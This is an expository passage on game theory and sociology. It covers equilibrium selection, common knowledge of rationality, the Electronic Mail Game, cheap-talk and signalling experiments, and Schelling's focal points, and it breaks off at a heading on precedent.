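Penalties and the chase are easy cases because a player in a zero-sum game does not need to predict the opponent. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 2/5, Moriarty's average payoff is 40, even if Moriarty reasons badly or has never heard of game theory. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but Nash noted that they are exactly the pairs of "good strategies", so any good strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any good strategy for the other. Game theorists call this property *interchangeability*.

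The equilibria of the path game are not interchangeable. Both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another, but if ego keeps left and alter keeps right, they collide. Ego can know every equilibrium, and that alter will play a strategy from one of them, and still not know which way to go. Ego can guarantee an average payoff of 1/2 by tossing a coin, but that gives up the chance of always passing.

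Defining, selecting and reaching an equilibrium are therefore separate tasks. Nash defined equilibrium by stating a condition that the players' choices have to meet. Selecting an equilibrium means choosing one of the combinations that meet this condition, which is essential on the path but unnecessary in the chase, where there is only one. Reaching an equilibrium means that players who start elsewhere end up there, and this is a problem in both games. Even with a single equilibrium, Holmes and Moriarty could keep revising their choices in a circle without ever reaching it.

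Nash saw that selection was a problem, and his work on bargaining suggested a method that Harsanyi and Selten later developed. For a game with two players and two actions each, the method takes what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, multiplies the two losses, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. In one of Nash's examples the products are 30 and 6, and he wrote that empirical tests showed a tendency toward the equilibrium with 30, though he gave no details. On the path, a walker who alone departs from either rule loses 1, so both products are 1 and the method can't choose between the rules. Nash also required a rational prediction to be unique, and a theory that treats left and right alike can single out only the coin toss. Two walkers who each tossed a coin would block each other half the time.

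## What follows from each side knowing the other is rational

Two people who both want to pass could perhaps do better than a coin toss if they knew more about each other. In game theory, a *rational* player picks a best response to whatever they believe the other will do, even if that belief is wrong or strange. A walker who believes for no reason that alter will keep right is rational to keep right too. But if ego also knows that alter is rational, and knows that alter knows the same about ego, ego can rule out some beliefs about what alter will do. With enough knowledge of this kind, perhaps only one belief would be left.

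### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it. It is *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end.

A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference. In a simple case, two people at a picnic both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not their own, so both know that somebody is messy. But the first diner doesn't know whether her own face is clean. If it were, the second diner would see no sauce, so she doesn't know that he knows somebody is messy.

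The cook now announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy people have wiped it off. At the first ring, nobody moves. At the second, both reach for a napkin. Each has worked out that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen this, concluded that the sauce was on their own face, and wiped it off at the first ring. Both already knew that at least one face was messy, but the announcement made this common knowledge, and without it neither would have reached for a napkin.

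### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

Two bakers on the same street each have to decide tonight, without consulting the other, whether to open at 6, 7 or 8 tomorrow. There are twelve customers. If the bakers open at the same time, they get six each. If they open an hour apart, the earlier one gets ten and the later one two, and if they open two hours apart, the earlier one gets all twelve. Getting up for a 6 o'clock opening costs a baker 4, and for a 7 o'clock opening 1. These are the payoffs for either baker:

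| | Other opens at 6 | Other opens at 7 | Other opens at 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens at 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Opens at 7 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Opens at 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Opening at 7 beats opening at 8 whatever the other baker does, so a rational baker won't open at 8. Opening at 7 beats opening at 6 only if she thinks the other is more likely than not to open at 8. She can't think that if she knows the other's payoffs and that the other is rational. Once she rules out the other opening at 8, opening at 6 beats opening at 7, so both open at 6 and get 2 each. They would have got 6 each if both had opened at 8, but knowing that the other is rational doesn't help them do that.

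The first of this argument's two steps assumes only that each baker is rational, and the second assumes that each also knows the other is. Games with more options can need a third step, in which each player relies on the other knowing that she is rational, or a fourth, and so on. Common knowledge of rationality covers however many steps a game requires.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how far this kind of reasoning goes. They called a choice *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the other player, where that belief gives weight only to choices the other player could defend in the same way, and so on. In two-player games, the rationalizable choices are exactly those that survive repeated elimination of any choice that another choice,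 or a random mixture of other choices, always beats.

In the path game, elimination removes neither option. Ego can justify keeping left at every level of reasoning about what alter expects, and can justify keeping right just as well. If ego chooses left and alter chooses right, they collide, even though both are rational and this is common knowledge between them. Each reasoned correctly but wrongly predicted the other's choice.

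Elimination removes no choices from the Holmes story either. Morgenstern thought that no reasoning could end the circle of guesses, but Bernheim held that such a circle fully justifies every choice in it.

Bernheim also gave a game with four options per player in which the only equilibrium is for both to play their second option. The first and third options are rationalizable through a circle like Holmes's. If both players stuck to those two and were equally good at outguessing each other, they would average 3.5 each, compared with 3 in the equilibrium. He concluded that rationality requires only consistent beliefs from a player who has to choose without knowing the other's choice, and that equilibrium adds a psychological assumption about what people expect. He is right as far as logic goes, and it follows that common knowledge of rationality helps most when people, like the bakers, have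 options that no belief about the other could justify. It doesn't help the walkers at all.

Bicchieri (1988), in *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*, reached a similar conclusion for games with several equilibria. Because many beliefs are rational in these games, no player can be certain what the others believe about them. She argued that theorists therefore have to model how beliefs form. If the players all shared a theory of what would happen if someone acted differently, their beliefs would eventually converge, but being rational doesn't guarantee that they share one.

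### What players need to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, started from Nash equilibrium and looked for the least knowledge that guarantees it. They counted a player as knowing something if the player gives it probability 1.

Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result is that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This is because a rational player who knows the others' choices picks a best response to them, and an equilibrium is a set of mutual best responses. The players don't need to know that anyone else is rational. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players are in equilibrium although one thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is irrational.

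But for the walkers on the path, this result assumes what they are trying to find out. Aumann and Brandenburger's second result assumes less. It concerns *conjectures*, the probabilities a player gives to the other's possible choices. If two players each know the other's payoffs and conjecture, and know that the other is rational, then their conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts from the assumption that alter knows ego's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that ego is rational. Any choice that alter thinks ego might make must therefore be a best response to ego's conjecture. The same is true with the names swapped. So each conjecture, read as a mixed strategy, contains only best responses to the other, which is Nash's condition.

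In the chase, suppose Holmes thinks Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 90%. Holmes then does best to get out at Canterbury. Moriarty knows Holmes's conjecture, so he is sure Holmes will get out there, and he does best to stop there himself. But Holmes knows all this about Moriarty, so he can't think Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 90%. The only conjectures that avoid such a contradiction are that Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5 and Holmes with probability 2/5.

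The walkers' conjectures can match any of the path game's three equilibria. If each thinks the other is equally likely to go left or right, they can still collide, because the equilibrium is in their beliefs, not their actions. The theorem gives no reason for them to hold one pair of conjectures rather than another.

Aumann and Brandenburger admitted that knowing what someone else thinks is a strong requirement. They gave an example of how it could happen, in which a car buyer knows a salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her.

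The two-player theorem requires no common knowledge, although many theorists had thought that Nash equilibrium depended on some form of it, and Aumann himself had written in 1987 that common knowledge underlies all of game theory. Players can be in Nash equilibrium without common knowledge of rationality, and the path game shows that common knowledge of rationality isn't enough by itself to guarantee one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes the ideas that it is necessary and that it is sufficient as common misconceptions.

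### Three or more players

With three players, two of them may have different conjectures about the third, so it isn't clear which conjecture belongs in the equilibrium. Even when everyone agrees about each individual, the two-player conditions are too weak to guarantee an equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each show one side of a coin. Rowena wins if the sides match, and Colin wins if they don't. A third player, Matt, can take a payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which gives him 3 if the sides match and 0 if they don't.

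All three think that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails. But Matt also thinks that the two will match three times out of four. His bet is then worth 2.25 on average, so he is rational to make it. Everybody's payoffs, rationality and beliefs are common knowledge. Yet this is not a Nash equilibrium, because players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently. If Rowena and Colin did so with even odds, they would match half the time, and the bet would be worth only 1.5.

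Aumann and Brandenburger's third result rules this out under stronger conditions. Payoffs and rationality must again be mutual knowledge, and each player's conjecture about the others' choices taken together must be common knowledge. The players must also have a *common prior*, meaning they could all have started with the same probabilities and come to differ only because they received different information. Then all the other players hold the same conjecture about each player's choice, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

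Rowena, Colin and Matt can't have a common prior. Whichever side Rowena shows, she thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin's will match it, so her prior must put the chance of a match at 50%. Matt's prior puts it at 75%. Aumann and Brandenburger also gave examples in which the players have a common prior and know each other's conjectures through many levels, but not all, and still don't reach equilibrium.

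### Tutić's argument for Parsons

Tutić used these results to argue that Parsons had been right about game theory in the main. He started with a two-player game and three states of the world. He left the choices abstract, but they fit two walkers at a bridge too narrow for both:

| | Alter gives way | Alter goes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ego gives way | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| Ego goes first | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

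The game has two equilibria in which one walker goes first and the other gives way, and a third in which each tosses a coin. The three states are equally likely, and each walker learns only part of the truth about which one holds:

| State | Ego | Alter | What ego knows | What alter knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α | Gives way | Gives way | It is α or β | It is α or γ |
| β | Gives way | Goes first | It is α or β | It is β |
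| γ | Goes first | Gives way | It is γ | It is α or γ |

In state α, ego thinks there is a 50% chance that alter will give way. Giving way earns ego an expected (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, and going first earns an expected (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so giving way is a best response. The same holds for alter. Both are rational, and both give way. But this is not an equilibrium, because either of them would have got 5 instead of 3 by going first. They can end up here because neither knows what the other will choose.

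Tutić used the example to show that rationality isn't enough, but it also shows that common knowledge of rationality isn't enough. In γ, ego knows that alter will give way and goes first, which is also a best response, and the same goes for alter in β. Both are rational in all three states, so each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this about them, and so on.

He then turned to sociologists who present Nash equilibrium as a solution to double contingency that relies on individual rationality instead of Parsons's shared norms. He argued that if rational people reach an equilibrium only when they also know a good deal about each other's choices, then individual rationality isn't enough. In real life, people often know what others will do because they share a culture, so the game-theoretic solution depends on shared culture, as Parsons's does.

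Tutić extended the argument to Hobbes's problem. Game theorists have shown that self-interested people can sustain cooperation in an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example if both follow the rule of cooperating until the other cheats. Some took this as proof that order needs no shared norms. Tutić replied that the players keep to such a rule because they are rational and know that the rule is in force.

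### Shared knowledge and shared norms

This argument's claim that individual rationality isn't enough is sound and counts against Berger and Hammer. Its further claim, that the missing knowledge is what Parsons calls culture, is weaker.

Aumann and Brandenburger give conditions that guarantee an equilibrium, but they note that players can also "blunder into a Nash equilibrium" without meeting them. Two walkers who both keep left from habit, without thinking about each other, are in equilibrium even though neither knows anything about the other. So Tutić can say that rational players who lack the knowledge these conditions require may miss equilibrium, but not that every equilibrium requires that knowledge.

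The knowledge also doesn't have to be shared the way a language is. Suppose ego has noticed that alter's dog always pulls alter to the left, and alter has noticed that ego always walks on the left to pick blackberries. Each knows what the other will do, and they pass each other every morning. But they know different things for different reasons, and neither thinks that anyone *ought* to keep left. If ego turned up on the right one day, alter would be surprised but not indignant. They forecast each other's behavior but make no demands on each other, a distinction Parsons blurred.

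Conversely, people can share a norm without knowing what others will do. Everyone in a town may agree that younger people should give way on the bridge, and know that everyone agrees. But some young people are in a hurry, so an older person who meets a younger one still has to guess whether they will give way.

Tutić conceded part of this. He wrote that his approach, which represents culture only as strict requirements on what people know, does not capture Parsons's idea of internalized norms. He thought this strengthened his case, since it means that even coldly rational people need shared cultural patterns. But if "cultural patterns" means only that expectations match, the dog and the blackberries would count as culture, and Parsons meant much more than that. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, surveyed theories that treat norms as ways of selecting an equilibrium and similarly concluded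 that a pure theory of rational choice seems unable in principle to explain what makes a norm binding or why it motivates people.

### Norms as signals

In *Social norms as choreography*, the American economist Herbert Gintis put norms into the theory directly. He rejected the idea that norms are Nash equilibria, because he thought it was usually implausible that players had the knowledge Nash equilibrium requires. He instead used Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, in which a device picks a combination of choices according to odds that everyone knows and tells each player only their own part. These odds are a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey.

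Tutić's three states work as such a device. Suppose the device picks one of them at random and tells each walker whether to go first or give way. A walker told to go first knows that the other will give way, and gets 5 by obeying instead of 3. A walker told to give way gets 2.5 on average whether they obey or not. Nobody gains by disobeying, and the walkers average about 3.3 each, compared with 2.5 if each tosses their own coin. So behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium in state α is part of a correlated equilibrium across all three states.

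Aumann proved in 1987 that if players have a common prior and are rational in every state, their choices together form a correlated equilibrium. In Gintis's account, a social norm coordinates the players in place of the device. If the norm is that the older person goes first, the two walkers can look at each other and know who should go. The older one gets 5, and the younger one gets 2 instead of the 0 that pushing on would bring. Gintis adds the assumption that people obey a norm when they lose nothing by doing so. Tutić's device also requires this assumption, because a walker told to give way has no positive reason to do it.

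Parsons assumed that settled interaction continues. This account improves on his in one respect, by explaining why it does. Each person does at least as well by following the norm as by breaking it, as long as others follow it, so the interaction does not need guilt or disapproval to continue. *Bayesian Rationality and Social Epistemology*, a chapter by Gintis, also treats the norm as the source of the common prior, and *Homo Socialis* (2015) proposes correlated equilibrium as the basis for modelling norms throughout sociology.

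But Aumann's theorem is not enough to ensure that Gintis's walkers coordinate. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, including the one in which two walkers on the path each toss their own coin and block each other half the time. A common prior and rationality allow that equilibrium as well as the one in which both keep left, so the norm has to select between them.

### The dispute over the common prior

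Tutić calls the assumption of a common prior problematic, even though his own model includes it. Game theorists call the idea behind it the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi. An argument for it is that two people with exactly the same information should assign the same probabilities, because any reason one of them had for a higher figure seems to be further information.

One objection to the common prior assumption comes from Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which Bernheim used. In that theory, a rational person's probabilities must be consistent with each other and with the evidence, but the person can start from almost any probabilities. Another objection comes from Aumann's 1976 proof that if people have a common prior and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Two racegoers could not then tell each other their odds and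 go on disagreeing. A defender can reply that such people never quite have common knowledge of each other's opinions, or that they reason badly. Both replies are plausible, but they make it doubtful that the assumption describes real people well enough to explain how they coordinate.

Gintis answers that people get their common prior from their society's culture. This is believable for two people from the same town, who grew up seeing everyone keep left. It fails when a walker from a town that keeps left meets one from a town that keeps right. They have different priors because their cultures differ, and they are the people who most need help predicting each other.

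Even within one town, the norm comes from outside the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, most of the social science literature treats norms as given. Habermas and Luhmann had criticized Parsons for the same thing. "The older person goes first" and "the younger person goes first" are both correlated equilibria on the bridge, and they differ only in who gets the 5. Gintis can explain why a town would keep either rule, but to explain why it has one and not the other, he would need an account of how its people first came to expect it of each other.

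## Communication: messages, codes and common knowledge

Two walkers who can talk could agree on a side. Parsons held that people can communicate only because they already share a code, whereas Luhmann held that they develop a shared code by communicating. Vanderstraeten adds that Parsons's ego and alter overcome double contingency more by introspection than by talking, since each comes to recognize the same norms. But a shared code may not be enough, because ego and alter can understand a message perfectly and still not know what to do.

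### Confirming the confirmation

When ego and alter are face to face, a few words are usually enough to make a plan common knowledge. Ego says "left", alter nods, and each sees that the other has understood. At a distance, messages can get lost. If ego hears nothing back, ego can't tell whether alter got the message. If alter confirms it, alter can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and every further confirmation leaves its sender with the same doubt. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) models this problem as a game in which computers send the confirmations.

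The numbers in this version are invented. Two friends, ego and alter, want to meet every Sunday, either at a café or at a lake. One Sunday in five the lake is frozen and they should meet there to skate. Otherwise they should meet at the café. They get 2 each if both go to the right place and 0 each if both go to the wrong one. If they split up, the one at the café gets 0 and the one at the lake gets −3. Only ego can see the lake from home. When it is frozen, ego's computer sends alter's a message, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each friend's screen shows how many messages their own computer has sent.

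Suppose ego goes to the café whenever there is no ice.

1. Alter's screen shows 0. Either there is no ice (probability 0.8), or there is ice and ego's message got lost (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). The chance of ice is only about 2%, so alter goes to the café.
2. Ego's screen shows 1. Either the message got lost (0.1), or it arrived and alter's confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The first is more likely, at about 53%, and in that case alter is at the café. Going to the lake would earn ego at most 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 3, or about −0.6, and the café earns 0. So ego goes to the café, despite having seen the ice.
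3. Alter's screen shows 1. Either alter's confirmation got lost, in which case ego is at the café, or ego's next message did. The odds are the same as in step 2, so alter goes to the café too.

The same calculation applies when the screens show 2, 3 or 50, so the friends never skate. After 50 messages, each knows about the ice, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. Yet if they had seen the ice while standing side by side, going to the lake together would have been an equilibrium.

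A better connection doesn't help. Even if only one message in a million got lost, an unconfirmed message would still be slightly more likely to have gone missing than its confirmation, and going to the lake would still earn at most about −0.5. Reducing the loss from standing alone at the lake from 3 to 1 would help, because going there could then earn ego up to 0.4 in step 2, and the argument would stop.

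Sending fewer messages helps too. Suppose alter's computer never confirms anything. Ego then knows that the message arrived with probability 90%, and if alter goes to the lake whenever the message arrives, ego's expected payoff from going is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. When alter receives the message, alter knows that ego is going. They skate together on nine icy Sundays out of ten. Automatic confirmation spoils this because, when no confirmation comes, ego has more reason to think the message was lost.

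Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, found an equilibrium of this kind when sending messages is voluntary and costly. A single message is enough in that equilibrium, but in another the players ignore messages altogether. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together, and suggested that it may also hold when messages are voluntary. Whether one message is enough therefore depends on which equilibrium people are in, which the message itself can't determine.

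Most people don't reason like the two friends. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 participants on a coordination game in which knowledge could be shared to various depths without being common. Participants tried to coordinate even at the shallowest depths, despite huge penalties. This lowered their payoffs in that game, but if the two friends both treated one message as enough and ignored the confirmations, ego would average 1.5 on icy Sundays and alter 1.8, instead of 0 each.

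### A promise that anyone would make

Messages can also fail when every one of them arrives. Robert Aumann gave an example in 1990, which Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, reproduces. It is a variant of the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares separately:

| | Alter hunts stag | Alter hunts hares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ego hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
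| Ego hunts hares | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hares. Let q be the probability that alter hunts stag. Ego earns 9q on average by hunting stag and 7 + q by hunting hares, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 7/8.

Now alter says, "I'll hunt the stag." If alter means it, alter wants ego to hunt the stag too, because alter then gets 9 instead of 0. If alter secretly plans to hunt hares, alter still wants ego to hunt the stag, because alter then gets 8 instead of 7. Alter would make the promise either way, so ego learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

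The argument applies to the narrow bridge, where one walker has to give way, but not to the path. On the path, a walker who is going left wants the other to keep left, and a walker who is going right wants the other to keep right, so neither has any reason to lie. On the bridge, each walker wants the other to give way whatever they plan to do themselves. If the other gives way, a walker who goes first gets 5 instead of 0, and a walker who also gives way gets 3 instead of 2. So even a walker who is about to step aside might shout "I'm coming through!"

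### What people do with costless messages

Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody *cheap talk*. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument on 160 people in Manchester, who played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In some sessions both players first announced their intended choices. In an ordinary stag hunt, the safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player planning to choose it had no reason to mislead. In the game of Aumann's type, the safe choice earned 700 points, or 900 if the other player took the risk, so a player planning to choose it gained by persuading the other to take the risk.

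| | Ordinary game | Aumann's type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both took the risk, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Kept to an announcement of the risky choice | 87% | 45% |

People made much the same announcements in both games, but in Aumann's type of game they did not do what they had announced more than half the time. Messages even increased mismatched choices in that game, from 27% to 47% of outcomes.

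Charness found nearly the opposite in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent a written note saying which option they intended to play, and then both chose. Senders promised the risky option in 95% of cases. After such a note, 94% of senders kept the promise and 94% of receivers trusted it. Both players took the risk in 86% of all pairs, compared with 19% when there were no notes. The results hardly differed across three sets of payoffs, which required ego to be between 2/3 and 7/8 sure that alter would take the risk.

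He then reversed the order, so that senders chose their action before writing the note, and receivers knew this. Players took the risk only 52% of the time after a note that promised it, and the overall results did not differ significantly from those without notes. The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument was compelling when someone decides before speaking, but much less clear when they speak first.

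The receiver can't see the sender's action whether she writes the note before or after choosing, so the order should make no difference to calculating players. It probably matters because an undecided sender can still be swayed by her own note. If she expects the receiver to believe it, hunting the stag is her best choice. If he expects her to think this way, he has reason to believe it. The note gives both players a starting point for their expectations about each other's expectations. A tendency to keep written promises doesn't fully explain the effect, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma that Charness ran for comparison, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time and about 90% of all choices were defections.

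The two studies also differ in who could speak, but the evidence on how that affects coordination is inconsistent. In a 1992 study of an ordinary stag hunt, cited by Charness, pairs reached the best outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player sent a message and 90% when both did. In Agranov's *Communication in stag hunt games* (2024), the corresponding rates were 20%, 90% and 51%, so pairs did better with one speaker than with two. Agranov split 136 people recruited online across six set-ups, so each rate is based on about twenty players.

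The advantage of a single speaker is clearer when the two players prefer different equilibria. Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, reviews an experiment on the *Battle of the Sexes*, in which both players want to make the same choice but each has a different favourite. They coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both announced an intention and 95% when only one did. A single speaker makes one proposal that the other can accept, whereas two speakers can each propose their own favourite and still have no agreement. This is close to Luhmann's idea that any first move will do, except that here the experimenter decides who makes it. In Chicken, the kind of game the walkers play on the bridge, one-way messages raised coordination only from 48% to 53%, as Aumann's argument would suggest.

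Recent experiments mostly refine these findings. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, let players in a Battle of the Sexes game tell each other their private preferences. About 80% told the truth, and players again earned more when only one of them could speak. In *Communication increases cooperation among students* (2025), pairs in a stag hunt chose the stag more often over repeated trials only if they could communicate. Agranov (2024) found a limit to the benefit of communication. In a second stag hunt, where only one player gained from the better outcome, pairs reached it 2% of the time without messages and 27% or 28% with them. These players proposed the stag much less often, though most didn't break promises.

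### Lewis's signalling game

The students in Barcelona could use the notes because they all read Catalan. In 1969 the American philosopher David Lewis asked how signals could first get a meaning, and answered with a game whose players need no prior language.

Suppose ego stands on a hill and can see which of two paths through a marsh is dry. Alter, down below, can't. Each path is dry half the time. Ego can raise a red flag or a blue one, and alter then takes the left path or the right. Both get 1 if alter takes the dry path and 0 otherwise. Ego has four possible rules for raising flags and alter has four for reacting to them. These are the average payoffs, which are the same for both players:

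| | Red: go left; blue: go right | Red: go right; blue: go left | Always go left | Always go right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red if left is dry, blue if right is | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue if left is dry, red if right is | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always blue | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Six of the sixteen combinations are Nash equilibria. In two of them, which Lewis called *signalling systems*, the flags always lead alter to the right path. In the other four, ego always raises the same flag and alter always takes the same path. Neither can gain by changing alone, because alter learns nothing from a flag that never varies and ego cannot affect alter's path by raising a different one.

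Mixed strategies add infinitely many more. Let x be the probability that ego raises red when the left path is dry, and y the probability when the right path is. Let u be the probability that alter goes left on seeing red, and v the probability on seeing blue. The average payoff is then

1/2 + (x − y)(u − v)/2

If u and v differ, ego does best to make x and y differ as much as possible, and alter then does best to do the same with u and v. This leads to one of the two signalling systems. In the only other equilibria, x = y and u = v, so the flags carry no information, alter ignores them, and the payoff is 1/2. These equilibria resemble the two walkers tossing coins, because if ego became even slightly more likely to raise red for the left path, alter would do best to follow the flags every time.

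Either code would serve equally well. The four payoffs in the top left corner of the table, where ego and alter each use one of the two codes, are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the same as in the path game. Ego and alter could use a code to choose a side of the path, but choosing a code is the same problem.

The smallest version of Lewis's game is still a standard test case, for example in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), where the receiver has to learn what the signals mean from the rewards. According to *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), evolutionary models of large populations that mix at random always end in one of the two signalling systems. When the players form networks instead, the simulations also produce groups with *hybrid* systems, in which ego signals in the first code and reads in the second, while alter does the reverse.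 They understand each other perfectly, like a French speaker and a German speaker who each speak their own language and understand the other's. So communication requires ego to read the code that alter signals in, which is a weaker condition than the single common code that Parsons had in mind.

### Building a code in the laboratory

Lewis's players know that the flags are signals, which flags there are and who raises them. Two experiments took some of this away.

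In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, Galantucci (2005) had ten pairs play a video game from separate locations. Each player moved a figure around four connected rooms, each marked with an icon, and saw only the room the figure was in. The two had to end up in the same room after at most one move each, which they would manage half the time by chance. They could communicate only by drawing on a pad whose trace drifted downward and faded quickly, so they could not produce letters, numerals or most pictures. Each pair started with 50 points and had to reach 100. A win added 2 points, a loss subtracted 4, and each minute of play subtracted 1.

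Nine of the ten pairs succeeded within three hours, taking 76 minutes on average, though one of them needed repeated hints from the experimenters. In a later test, the eight pairs that had succeeded without hints gained an average of 22.5 points in five minutes with the pad and lost 16.5 in five minutes without it.

Galantucci saw pairs develop a code in two ways. Four pairs stopped playing and toured the rooms together, drawing a sign in each one so that its meaning was obvious. They took 15 to 48 minutes. The other six pairs learned by using signs. A player would see an unknown sign, move at random, find the partner in a certain room, and try the same sign later to see what happened. Four of these six pairs succeeded without help, taking 80 to 135 minutes.

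The finished codes were very different. Some pairs numbered the rooms and drew as many lines as the room's number, some imitated the icons, and two pairs drew a line on the left or right of the pad to show which side of the map they were on. This last code didn't distinguish upper rooms from lower ones, but the players could usually work out which was meant from their own position.

The pair that failed also had signs, but one player used the same sign sometimes for the room he was in and sometimes for the room he was heading to. He took no notice of his partner's attempts to settle on one meaning. After more than 160 minutes the partner was visibly frustrated, and the experimenters stopped the game.

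A good code didn't always matter most. Eight pairs went on to larger maps, where they had to hunt a prey together and later avoid enemies as well. In the last game, with 16 rooms, one pair had agreed signs for 14 of them and still hadn't won after 150 minutes. Another had signs for only seven and won in 62 minutes, because the players had developed a silent routine for dividing up the search and drew signs only at important moments.

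Galantucci's players knew that marks on the pad came from a partner, but the players in Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie's *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (2009) had no separate channel for messages. Each player moved a stick man around a box of four coloured squares. Both could see both figures move, but each saw only the colours in their own box. They scored if they finished on the same colour, and at least one colour was always present in both boxes. Players could signal only by moving, so they had to show that a movement was a signal as well as what it meant.

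Seven of twelve pairs managed it in about 40 minutes. Their best runs of consecutive points ranged from 14 to 83, while the pairs that failed never got beyond 7. In two of the seven successful pairs, one player invented a complete code and kept using it until the other noticed. The other five successful pairs built their codes gradually. First both players got into the habit of going to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it. Eventually a player without red did something odd, such as running back and forth along one side of the box, to mean roughly "no red". The partner recognized this as a message, and after some trial and error they agreed on a second colour to use instead. If that colour was blue, the odd movement came to mean "blue", and signs for the remaining colours followed easily.

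Scott-Phillips and colleagues tested how much the habit mattered by changing one rule for twelve new pairs. The colour on which a pair had just scored was never available to both players in the next round, so they could no longer succeed by always going to the same colour. Any of the earlier codes would still have worked perfectly, but only two of the twelve pairs succeeded. Across both groups, 17 pairs included a player who tried to signal with a repetitive movement. The partner understood in all six pairs that had a habitual colour, but in only three of the eleven that didn't. A habitual colour helps because alter expects ego to go straight to red, for example, so running back and forth stands out as a message.

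### What the players brought with them

Both experiments support Luhmann in that the players began without a code and produced one by interacting. The codes also reflected their history. One of Galantucci's pairs kept counting lines up to 16, long after this had become impractical, because they had started that way with four rooms.

But the players shared a lot before they began. They all spoke a language, so they knew what signals were and that people use them. They had the same instructions, knew that their partner had them too, and both gained by cooperating. Galantucci's players could count, and two pairs numbered the rooms in reading order, left to right and top to bottom. The experiments show that people can do without a shared code, which Parsons thought they needed, as long as they share enough other things. It is hard to say how much is enough, since five of twelve pairs of fluent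 speakers made no progress in the first version of the colour game. *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication* describes a later game in which pairs also developed a vocabulary of signs, but one player has the role of teacher from the start, so the pair again has something to build on.

Players may not notice some of what they share. Of the six pairs in the colour game that settled on a habitual colour, three chose red, two blue, one green and none yellow. Scott-Phillips and colleagues attribute the preference to a human perceptual bias toward red, which would have helped two strangers pick the same colour without a message.

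## Coordination by salience, precedent and limited reasoning

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that strangers can often coordinate without communicating, because both settle on whatever stands out. In his best-known puzzle, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), two people have to meet in New York the next day but can't tell each other where or when. Two people who picked a place and a minute at random would almost never meet, but according to the American Economic Association, many of Schelling's students gave the same answer, under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon.

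An answer that stands out like this is called a *focal point*, and the property of standing out is called *salience*. Schelling said in an interview with the Richmond Fed that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. His interest came from bargaining, where he thought something has to bring the two sides to "a common expectation of an outcome".

Suppose drivers in the walkers' country keep left. This doesn't change the payoffs on the path, but it may make both walkers think of keeping left. Harsanyi and Selten's method uses only payoffs, whereas Schelling also let players use everything else they know about the options, including their names, surroundings and history.

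On the narrow bridge, a focal point favours one of the walkers. For example, an old sign might give priority to people walking uphill. Schelling thought people would accept this for the same reason that Gintis's younger walker gives way to the older one. Experiments support him mostly in games where the players' interests don't conflict.

### Precedent

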